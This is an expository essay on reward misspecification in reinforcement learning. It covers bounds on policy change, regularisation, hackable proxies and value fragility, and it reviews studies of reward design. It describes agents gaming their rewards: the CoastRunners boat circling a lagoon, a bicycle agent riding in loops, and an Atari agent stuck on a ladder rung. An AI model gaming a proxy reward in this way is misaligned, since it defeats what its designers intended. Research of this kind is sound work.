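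The delivery robot does not discount, so using the formula would mean dividing by zero. Its routes are short enough that we can count steps instead. The most damaging change of size ε lowers the reward on all 10 steps of the safe route and raises it on all four steps of the short route, reducing the gap between the routes by 14ε. At *c* = 0.01 the gap is 0.04, so no change smaller than about 0.0029 can affect the choice. If the designer changes only the step cost, the effects on the two routes partly cancel, and the cost can rise by 0.0067 before the robot switches to the short route.

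The same bounds apply when developers combine several rewards, as they do for most large language models. Xu represents the combination as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the text so far. If no component changes by more than ε, the average doesn't either. However, Xu's analysis keeps this weighting fixed, and changing it can also change the reward substantially. If two components' rewards for a response differ by 1, moving 10% of the total weight from one to the other changes that response's combined reward by 0.1.

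### Are ties too rare to matter?

One objection is that all of this depends on exact ties, which almost never happen. The borders between cones are infinitely thin, so a reward function chosen at random has zero probability of lying on one. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* makes a practical version of this point. It describes the relation between tasks and optimal policies as piecewise continuous with sparse breaks, and adds that exceptions can be constructed but did not appear in practice.

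This is a good reason to doubt that every small edit is dangerous, but it does not show that switches are rare. A reward function does not have to lie exactly on a border, only close enough for the edit to carry it across. If a designer picks the robot's step cost at random between 0 and 0.05, the chance of picking exactly 1/60 is zero, but the chance of picking a value within 0.001 below 1/60, where adding 0.001 changes the route, is one in 50. With 100 separate decisions like this one, each with its own threshold in the same range, the chance that the edit changes at least one of them is 87%. Long horizons make switches more likely when the choices lead to different futures, because a small difference per step adds up over many steps.

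Designers do not pick rewards at random either. Tuning a reward until the behaviour changes tends to produce the near-ties that random choice would avoid. For example, someone who wants a faster robot might raise the step cost by 0.001 at a time, see no effect for a while, and stop at 0.017, when the robot finally takes the short route. The reward is then just past a border, and a later edit made for an unrelated reason could easily send the robot back to the long route.

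Pass/fail rewards create many exact ties. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, all correct answers score the same, whether a proof is short or rambling, and whether the answer is in plain sentences or a structured data format. Individual tokens tie too. A token's action value is calculated assuming the best possible choices afterwards, so without discounting it is 1 if some continuation still reaches the right answer. A model could recover from almost any first word, so nearly its whole vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens, is tied at the first step.

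The textbook grid also has many policies that tie for best when every step gives a positive reward. Russell and Norvig point out that only the actions in the three squares where the agent could accidentally enter an exit then matter. The agent can take any of four actions in each of the other six squares, so 4⁶ = 4,096 policies are optimal.

Xu argues that ties are common in language because many continuations are equally valid, and proves that an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make any one of several tied actions better than another. A designer can use this to cause an abrupt switch on purpose. If correct answers in every format earn 1, a tiny bonus for one format makes the optimal policy use that format every time. A small penalty for length should select the shortest correct answers.

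A tie-breaker has to be small in total, however, not only per step. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001. Cutting an answer from 2,000 tokens to 200 reduces the penalty by 0.18, so the best policy would accept a drop of up to 18 percentage points in its chance of being correct. For the penalty to do nothing but break ties, its largest possible total has to be smaller than the smallest difference in expected reward that the designer cares about.

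Ties matter less when the tied actions are much the same. Many different first words can lead to equally good answers, and nobody would notice if the policy switched between two synonyms. But a pass/fail reward also leaves open whether the reasoning is honest and whether the model follows formatting instructions, and a tiny change in the reward can determine these as easily as it determines the choice of synonym.

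### Smoothing the switch

A second objection is that developers rarely train with the bare reward. They usually add regularisation, and this removes the jumps. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

e^(action value / α),

where the action values now include future bonuses. Two equally good actions therefore have equal probability, and no action has a probability of zero.

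With α = 0.1, the robot takes the safe route 51.0% of the time at a step penalty of 0.016 and 49.5% of the time at 0.017, so its behaviour no longer switches abruptly. But it falls on about one trip in 40 at either penalty, whereas the unregularised policy never fell at 0.016. Xu calls this a blurring of behaviour, and warns that a language model may give noticeable probability to subtly flawed text that scores almost as well as the best.

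The entropy bonus makes the switch gradual. A smaller α means fewer unwanted falls at low step costs but a steeper switch. With α = 0.001, the robot takes the safe route 98% of the time at a step cost of 0.016 and 12% of the time at 0.017. In general, for a choice between two actions, the probability of one rises from 10% to 90% as its action value rises by about 4.4α relative to the other's. This is 0.44 for α = 0.1 and 0.0044 for α = 0.001.

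Xu proves a general bound. If every reward changes by at most ε, the share of probability that moves between actions in any one situation is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

Changing the rewards by at most ε moves the action values by at most ε/(1 − γ), as before. When the values are turned into probabilities, a change of *D* in the values becomes a change of at most *D*/(2α) in the probabilities. Together, these limit the change in the probabilities to 500ε when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. A change of 0.0002 in the rewards can therefore move at most 10% of the probability. Once ε reaches 0.002, the bound is 100% or more and gives no information, because no two policies can differ by more than 100%.

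The true effect at that point can be nearly as large as the bound allows. In the two-machine example, suppose the first machine pays 0.500 per step and the second pays 0.502. The second is then ahead by an action gap of 0.2, and with α = 0.1 the best regularised policy picks the first machine 12% of the time. If the first machine's payments rise by 0.002 and the second's fall by 0.002, the first is ahead by 0.2 and the policy picks it 88% of the time. The policy varies smoothly with the reward, but changing each payment by 0.002 moves 76% of the probability from the second machine to the first.

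The bound also applies to one situation at a time. A language model makes hundreds of choices in a single answer, and small changes in each can add up to a large change in the whole answer.

#### Staying close to the starting model

Developers of language models more often use the drift penalty, with weight β. The best policy under it, proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(score/β), has the same form as the policy with an entropy bonus, so a similar bound follows. If no response's score changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves between responses is at most

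ε / (2β).

The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the score arrives once per response and does not accumulate over steps. With β = 0.1, changing every score by up to 0.002 can move at most 1% of the probability, even when measured over whole responses. The bound reaches 100%, and so stops limiting the change, only at ε = 0.2. If the reward and the penalty apply at every token and the objective discounts them, as in Xu's version, the factor returns and the bound for each token is ε/(2β(1 − γ)), the same as for the entropy bonus with β in place of α.

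For any two responses, the effect of the score is simple to calculate:

new odds = starting odds × e^(difference in score / β).

With the penalty, two responses with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. Xu calls the penalty a tie-breaker because it selects the optimal policy closest to the starting model. Suppose two correct answers get the same score and the starting model produces the first nine times as often as the second. The regularised policy keeps that ratio. If the designer then adds a bonus of 0.01 for the second answer, with β = 0.1, its share rises from 10% to about 11%. Without the penalty, the same bonus would raise its share to 100%.

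The protection is therefore strong against reward edits that are small compared with β, but weak against edits several times larger than β. It can also weaken abruptly when β changes. Suppose the starting model produces a certain response once in a million times, and that response scores 1 point more than everything else. With β = 0.1, the extra point multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the best policy produces it about 2% of the time. If the developers halve β to 0.05 and leave the reward unchanged, the multiplier becomes e²⁰, about 485 million, and the best policy produces that response 99.8% of the time.

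## When a small error in the reward does large harm

When the delivery robot's step cost rises from 0.016 to 0.017, the robot changes its whole route but loses only 0.004 of return under the old reward. So a large change in behaviour can cause only a very small loss. The loss is small for any reward function, as long as the error in the reward is small at every step.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose a reward function captured the intended objective exactly, and the specified reward never differed from this intended reward by more than ε. Any fixed policy would then earn nearly the same return under both. The rewards would differ by at most ε at each step, which with a discount factor of γ adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ).

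Let A be the best policy under the intended reward and B the best policy under the specified reward. Under the specified reward, B does at least as well as A. If we now score both by the intended reward, B's return can fall by at most ε/(1 − γ) and A's can rise by at most the same amount. Therefore

loss from following B instead of A ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, if every specified reward is within 0.001 of the correct value, the loss is at most 0.2. The loss in the two-machine example equals this limit. If a trained agent falls short of the best possible return under the specified reward, the shortfall can add an equal amount to the loss.

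The limit is tighter for a language model that gets one score per response, because errors can't add up over later steps. If a reward model were never wrong by more than 0.05 points, the best policy under it would lose at most 0.1 points of true reward.

### Long horizons

An error of 0.001 per step in the reward can reduce the agent's return by up to 0.2 at γ = 0.99, and by up to 20 at γ = 0.9999. How much a loss of 20 matters depends on the task. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, its best possible return is 10,000, so a loss of 20 hardly matters.

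A small error in the reward matters much more when the valuable event happens only once. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, but a bug adds 0.0002 at every step. Walking forever is then worth 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 2 at γ = 0.9999, so at the longer horizon the robot does better by never delivering.

### Errors that are small on average

The limit also holds only if the error is small everywhere. With a neural reward model, developers can measure only the average error on some set of data, and a small average still allows very large errors on rare cases.

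Suppose someone fits a reward to 1,000 of the robot's trips. In 999 of them it took the safe route, and in one it jumped straight into the pit. The fitted reward is correct for the safe route but gives the jump +2 instead of −1, so the average error is 0.003 per trip. The best policy under this reward is to jump into the pit every time, which loses 1.91 per trip under the correct reward with a penalty of 0.01 per step. With one jump in a million trips, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the best policy would still be to jump every time.

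This works whenever a bad policy is rare in the data. One can raise the reward for that policy until it looks best, and the rarer the policy is, the less this adds to the average error. Good coverage prevents this because, if every possible step makes up at least a fraction *q* of the data, an average error of *a* means that no single error exceeds *a*/*q*. The earlier limit then applies with *a*/*q* in place of ε. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens, so for some of them *q* is below 10⁻¹¹² and the limit is useless.

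The drift penalty helps less than one might expect. Suppose the starting model produces a certain bad response once in a million times, and β = 0.1. For that response to become as common as all others together, the reward model has to score it about 1.4 points above them. If it should score 1 point below them, the reward model has to overrate it by 2.4 points. Averaged over the starting model's output, this error is only 0.0000024. If the response were a million times rarer still, the reward model would have to overrate it by 3.8 points, but the average error would be nearly a million times smaller.

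These examples show that a reward can have a low average error and still lead to a large loss. They aren't evidence that real reward models make such errors, because I placed the errors where they would do the most damage, and Mirage, the maze reward, was also designed to mislead.

However, designers sometimes choose a flawed proxy (a reward that stands in for the intended one) for good reasons. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a traffic task where the aim is to shorten commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in the driving that the researchers examined, but the paper describes a policy that exploits the proxy and earns less true reward than typical human driving. It defines a proxy as hackable when the proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as human driving, but the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.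 A correlation found in the base policy's behaviour may disappear once the agent behaves differently.

### An underpriced fall

Setting the penalty for a fall too low does no harm while the robot keeps to the safe route, but it can do great harm once the robot switches routes. Suppose the true reward for a fall is −10, but the specified reward is still −1. The two routes compare as follows when the penalty for each step is 0.017.

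| Route | Specified return (fall = −1) | Intended return (fall = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Short | 0.832 | 0.382 |

The robot gains 0.002 under the specified reward by switching to the short route, but loses 0.448 under the intended one. The specified penalty for a fall is 9 too small, and the short route has a 5% chance of a fall, so the switch is worth 0.45 less under the intended reward than under the specified one.

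Until the switch, data from the safe route would contain no falls, so it would not reveal the mistake. A change of 0.001 to a different part of the reward exposed the mistake. With the correct penalty for a fall, the robot would keep to the safe route until the penalty for each step reached about 0.092.

### Means treated as ends

Rewarding something that should have no reward can do as much damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state world. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it has a small probability *p* of reaching a halfway state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state. The paper compares policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

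Let *M* = 100 and *p* = 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state, one in the halfway state and one at the goal. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per trip, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the halfway state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 2 for each step in the halfway state, to encourage the agent to get that far. Making round trips then earns the agent 102 in 102 steps, or 1 per step, while staying halfway earns it 2 per step. Staying there is therefore the best policy under this reward and the worst under the intended one. Any halfway reward above about 0.99 has this effect, although the reward for reaching the goal is 100.

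Without discounting, an error of 3 can cause a loss of up to 6 per step, so the loss of 1.97 here is within the limit. The error is about three times what the agent can earn per step, although it is small compared with the goal's reward of 100.

Learned rewards can pick up this error from the people who supply the judgements. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that concludes she likes vegetables has mistaken a means for an end. Marklund and colleagues model this confusion by making the specified reward a weighted average of the intended reward and each state's value, with weight *w* on the value. A state's value is the future reward a person expects from being there. In the example, the halfway state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the goal is only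 one step away. A weight of 3% therefore raises the halfway reward from −1 to about 1.9, and the agent stays there.

They prove that for any fixed share, however small, the agent gets stuck if *M* is large enough and *p* is small enough. In a given environment, though, some small shares are harmless. With *M* = 100 and *p* = 0.01, a share of 2% raises the halfway reward only to 0.96, and the agent keeps going to the goal.

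They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards can push the share to 100%. The method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward collected in each. If they also consider where each clip leaves the agent, and each clip is a single step from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function, up to a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture.

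The proofs about agents getting stuck cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards fit their definition exactly. They expect trouble where a high reward is hard to collect repeatedly but a state on the way to it is easy to revisit. As an example, they cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The trained agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there.

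Potential-based shaping would reward the same progress without this problem, because staying put would earn nothing extra.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when there is a proxy that is simpler than the intended reward but can never lead an agent astray. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the intended reward are unhackable, raising the return under the proxy can never lower the intended return.

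Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable, because the one ignored room can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. A proxy can also sometimes ignore differences in value between rooms and remain unhackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

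All this assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean each room, and that we use the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, 51% of the time, gets an average of 0.51 from the proxy. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time gets an average of 0.50. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, but the second does nearly three times as much cleaning.

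Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does and those that give every policy the same return, which makes them useless. The exception is when the intended reward gives every policy the same return, in which case every proxy is unhackable. The same result holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic ones, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the intended reward.

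The definition of hackability is so strict that a hackable proxy may do no harm at all. Suppose the delivery robot, with a step cost of either 0.010 or 0.011, can also jump into the pit. One policy always takes the short route, and another takes the safe route 98% of the time and jumps 2% of the time. The mixed policy scores higher at 0.010 (0.862 to 0.860), but the short route scores higher at 0.011 (0.856 to 0.852). The two rewards are hackable because they rank these two policies in opposite orders. Yet the safe route is best under both rewards, so optimising either one loses nothing under the other.

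Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because it counts behaviour that the proxy ranks low and the intended reward ranks high, even if no agent would come across it. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition from *Correlated Proxies* and describes it as less strict. That definition depends only on whether the best policy under the proxy is worse than the base policy, which is closer to what a designer wants to know.

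### Leaving something out

The cleaning robot that ignores the kitchen leaves one room dirty. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when an omission does far more damage. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the robot's reward counts only some of the attributes.

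One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and raises one pair by lowering the other by the same amount.

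| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Specified reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the reward | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising a reward that omits some of what people care about can first help them and then leave them worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. For example, a system rewarded for revenue but not for well-being could raise its score by trading any remaining well-being for more revenue.

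The harm depends on how low the attributes the reward omits can go. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would free no resources. The main theorem concerns worlds where lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others. In these worlds, omitting even one attribute brings utility below any given level if that attribute can fall far enough and the robot optimises fully.

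The theorem also assumes that every trade-off eventually lowers utility. This usually happens because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough if they shrink to zero, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources. If people would always swap one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, and the two used the same resources, a robot could move everything into revenue and nobody would be worse off. The harm also disappears if the robot can leave the uncounted attributes exactly as they are.

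### Is human value fragile?

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s, makes a broader argument about omissions. He concludes that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality will contain "almost nothing of worth". His argument, which relies on his earlier posts for much of its support, is roughly as follows.

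1. Human values have many parts, and no short rule generates them all.
2. Some of these parts are indispensable. If one of them is missing, the future is worth almost nothing, even if all the others are present.
3. A powerful optimiser that lacks one of these parts will not acquire it by itself.
4. Optimisers of this kind will shape the future if people give up control of it.

The essay uses thought experiments to support the claim that some parts of human value are indispensable. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. Another might seek the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it had discovered, loved or helped anyone. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible. He claims only that more than one part is indispensable,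 not that every part is. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares human value to a phone number, because dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence lacking some of our values would have no reason to rewrite its goals, because the missing values are the ones by which we judge those goals to be wrong. He also rejects the argument that boredom must be universal because it is useful. In his view, usefulness justifies exploring only as long as it helps an optimiser achieve its goals, after which most optimisers would repeat the best option they had found.

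The weakest step in the argument is the claim that leaving out one part loses nearly everything, because this depends on how the parts combine. In the recommender example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. If the reward leaves out only well-being, the best policy under it achieves a utility of 17.3 out of a possible 20, a loss of 13%. If utility were the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, the same omission would reduce it to zero. Phone numbers are like the product. Yudkowsky's examples are meant to be too, and the one about consciousness is the most convincing, since it is hard to see what discoveries are worth if nobody experiences anything. But this is a judgement about values, and people can reasonably differ, since someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would see little loss in a lifeless universe.

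A second doubt is whether the reward will contain the kind of error that does large harm. In the traditional argument, as Katja Grace describes it in her post *But exactly how complex and fragile*, the future we want is hard to write down, and most futures that fit a slightly wrong description would be worthless. A written list can leave out something we value, whereas a reward fitted to human judgements may include everything and get some of the weights wrong, which can be much less harmful. If the recommender's reward counts all four attributes but gives well-being a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is 0.1%. At a weight of 0.5, it is 3%.

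Those losses are small because the recommender can shift resources gradually. The delivery robot has to choose between whole routes, so an error in the penalty for falls does no harm until it changes the route, and then it does a lot. A fitted reward may also be accurate only on behaviour like that in its data, and a strong optimiser will search for high scores elsewhere. Defenders of the fragility argument can therefore grant that learned rewards are good on average and still expect a bad outcome. But their argument then requires the optimiser to find a serious error, and whether it does depends on the particular reward model and how hard developers optimise it. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established the related claim that slight errors could be catastrophic because AI systems would seek power.

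*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a more empirical objection. It accepts that an AI with alien motivations will be harder to predict in new situations, but presents the alignment developers have already achieved, and how well machine learning generally handles unfamiliar inputs, as some reason for optimism. If today's systems behave well because of a mix of strange drives, those drives may be good enough.

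This evidence is relevant, but it covers only the amount of optimisation that developers have applied so far. The recommender's utility rises from 16 to 20 before it falls to 14.1, so its designers would at first see only improvement, even though its reward leaves out half of what they care about.

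## Why reading a reward function does not reveal the behaviour

It is easy to see from the recommender's reward that it leaves out well-being. Many faults are harder to see because they lie in what the reward leads to. Chess is an extreme case. Its reward function fits on one line (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and its rules fit in a booklet. Together they determine perfect play, but nobody has worked out whether White can force a win.

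A reward function is opaque when a reader knows the rule but cannot predict its consequences. How opaque it is depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who knows that a chess program is rewarded for winning can predict that it will beat most people once it is well trained, but not what it will play on move 20.

People also call neural networks opaque because nobody can work out a network's behaviour from its millions of weights, but this is a separate problem from predicting behaviour from the reward. If someone printed AlphaZero's policy as an enormous table, with a move for every position, anyone could look up what it does, but the reward would be no more useful for predicting those moves. Conversely, suppose a neural network controls a heater and gets a reward for keeping a room at 20 degrees. Without understanding any of the weights, a designer can predict that the room will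 stay near 20 degrees if training works.

### Scoring steps and choosing plans

A reward function scores one step at a time, but the best policy is the one with the largest total over many steps. A reader who has only the scores still has to work out which policy that is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well people do this. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students at American research universities, and gave each an hour to design a reward function with only four numbers.

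In the task, a game called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The four numbers are the rewards for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A simple correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The table compares this with the rewards two participants chose.

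| | Simple reward | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best policy when food and water are far apart | Alternate between them | Stay at the water | Stay at the water |

Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's grid, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. Even if it arrives before then, it eats for only about nine steps at 1.0 before becoming thirsty, and the nine steps back at −1.0 cancel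 the reward from eating. The 27-step trip therefore earns only the 2.7 from the walk to the food, or 0.1 per step.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the real goal as the best policy under the simple reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward whose best policy fails the task in at least some layouts. Imperfect training did not cause these failures, because the test used optimal policies.

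The participants talked aloud as they worked, which showed how they chose their numbers. Most of them (83%) ranked the states by how good each one seemed, as participant 25 did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all (97%) added hints to the simple reward, although every available learning algorithm could have learned without them.

They also worked by trial and error, each trying about four rewards. To see whether this had tied the rewards to particular algorithms, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. This test is rather easy to fail, because it ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen and counts a much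 better result from any of their other rewards with any of the three algorithms.

Booth and colleagues provided clearer evidence in a separate experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real goal. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A reward that did better than another at 0.99 also did better at 0.8 only slightly more than half the time. The discount factor can change both which policy is best and whether training finds it.

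This evidence all comes from one small game, and a professional would normally spend more than an hour designing a reward. But most real tasks have far more than four states to score, and their designers rarely have a correct answer to compare with.

### The same reward in another environment

Participant 23's reward works in some layouts and fails in others. Staying at the water earns about 0.5 per step. Based on the rules of the game, walking to the food when not thirsty and back to the water when thirsty averages about 0.6 per step if the food is three steps away and about 0.4 if it is nine steps away. So the agent should go and eat in the first case and stay at the water in the second. During the session, the participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

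Even a designer who has seen the environment may miss the part that matters. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the CoastRunners boat race mentioned earlier, in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The game gives no direct reward for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

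A careful reader could have predicted this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a run lasts 200 seconds, the course has 50 targets, and the boat can circle the lagoon every 10 seconds, hitting three targets each time. Circling then hits 60 targets, 20% more than finishing the course. But to make this calculation, the reader has to think of going in circles and know that the targets reappear, that three of them are close together, and that the run continues if the boat never finishes. The rule "points for hitting targets" includes none of these facts about the game.

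DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. OpenAI's result supports the slightly weaker claim that completing the course in the normal way is not optimal, since the agent scored more than is possible that way. A different route might score even more than circling in the lagoon.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A shaping reward that seemed reasonable led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Suppose the agent earns 0.01 for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle 40 metres across brings it about 40 metres closer and then takes it the same distance away, earning about 0.4. Three laps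 therefore earn more than a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

A designer could have caught this by adding up the bonus around any closed loop. Potential-based shaping, the fix that Ng and colleagues proposed, makes that total zero by subtracting on the way back whatever bonus the agent gained on the way out.

Time penalties can cause the opposite problem, where the agent ends the run as soon as it can. If the penalty per step is high enough, as in the earlier examples, the delivery robot should jump into the pit and the agent in the textbook grid should head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. Both examples assume the agent already knows the best way to the goal.

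A robot that is still learning may wander for a long time before it reaches the goal. At a step cost of 0.01, jumping straight into the pit returns −1.01, which is more than any delivery that takes over 201 steps. A robot that needs 300 steps to find the goal therefore does better by jumping, and may learn to jump before it learns the route. A reader can calculate the 201-step threshold from the reward alone, but how long the robot wanders depends on the training run.

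### When the reward is a neural network

In all these cases the reader can at least see the rule. A reward model has no readable rule, so the practical way to find out what it rewards is to give it a response and look at the score. The instructions to the human labellers are readable, but the network learned from the judgements the labellers made, which may differ from those the developers asked for. It may also have picked up a pattern in those judgements that nobody intended.

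A language model that gets one score for a finished response poses a different difficulty from Hungry Thirsty. There are no later rewards to trade off against earlier ones, so without a drift penalty the best response is the one with the highest score, but that response is hard to find. As calculated earlier, there are more than 10¹¹² possible 24-token continuations. A developer who scored a billion of them would have checked fewer than one in 10¹⁰³.

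This matters because the highest scores may go to behaviour nobody would think to check. In the same post as the boat race, OpenAI warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. A reward with a low average error can still lead to a large loss, as in the earlier example of the robot and the pit. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) attributes this mainly to optimisation moving the policy away from the data used to learn the reward. A developer who reads a few hundred scored responses and agrees with every score has therefore learned how the reward scores ordinary responses, but much less about how it scores the ones that training will find.

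### Checking rewards for self-driving cars

A reader who cannot find the best policy for a reward function can still use the function to compare two outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this with published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They could do the calculations for nine of the ten.

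The first check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return.

For example, suppose the car earns 1 for every kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked returns 0.

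A car that can drive safely should still do so, because a completed trip returns 10. The wrong ordering matters when the car can't avoid the risk. If ice on the road made every attempt end in a crash halfway, the best policy under this reward would still be to set out.

The second check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose we raise the crash penalty to 105. Crashing halfway now returns 5 − 105 = −100, so the reward passes the first check. Knox and colleagues then look for the indifference point, the probability *p* of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

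return when parked = *p* × (return of a completed trip) + (1 − *p*) × (return of a crash).

In the example this is 0 = 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), so *p* = 10/11. That means ten completed trips for every crash. Those ten trips cover 100 kilometres and the crashed one covers 5, which makes 105 kilometres per collision. The general formula is

kilometres per collision = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of the trip.

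Driving earns more reward than staying parked if the car crashes less than once every 105 kilometres. Each kilometre earns 1, so it takes 105 kilometres to offset the penalty of 105 for one crash. A designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it could drive 100,000 kilometres per crash would have to set the penalty at 100,000.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine published reward functions with rough estimates of how often American drivers crash. None required a car to be safer than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. The calculations leave out discounting. Knox and colleagues consider this correct for trips that end, but nearly all the papers discounted future rewards during training.

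If the penalty for crashing is too large, a car that drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car gets better. A low penalty may therefore be a sensible way to train the car, but a reader who takes it as a measure of how much the designers care about crashes will be misled.

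All eight of the research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove well enough. This tuning removes faults that show up in the trained agent's driving, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes like the boat's. But a crash penalty that is too small will go uncorrected if it would affect the car's decisions only in conditions nobody has tested.

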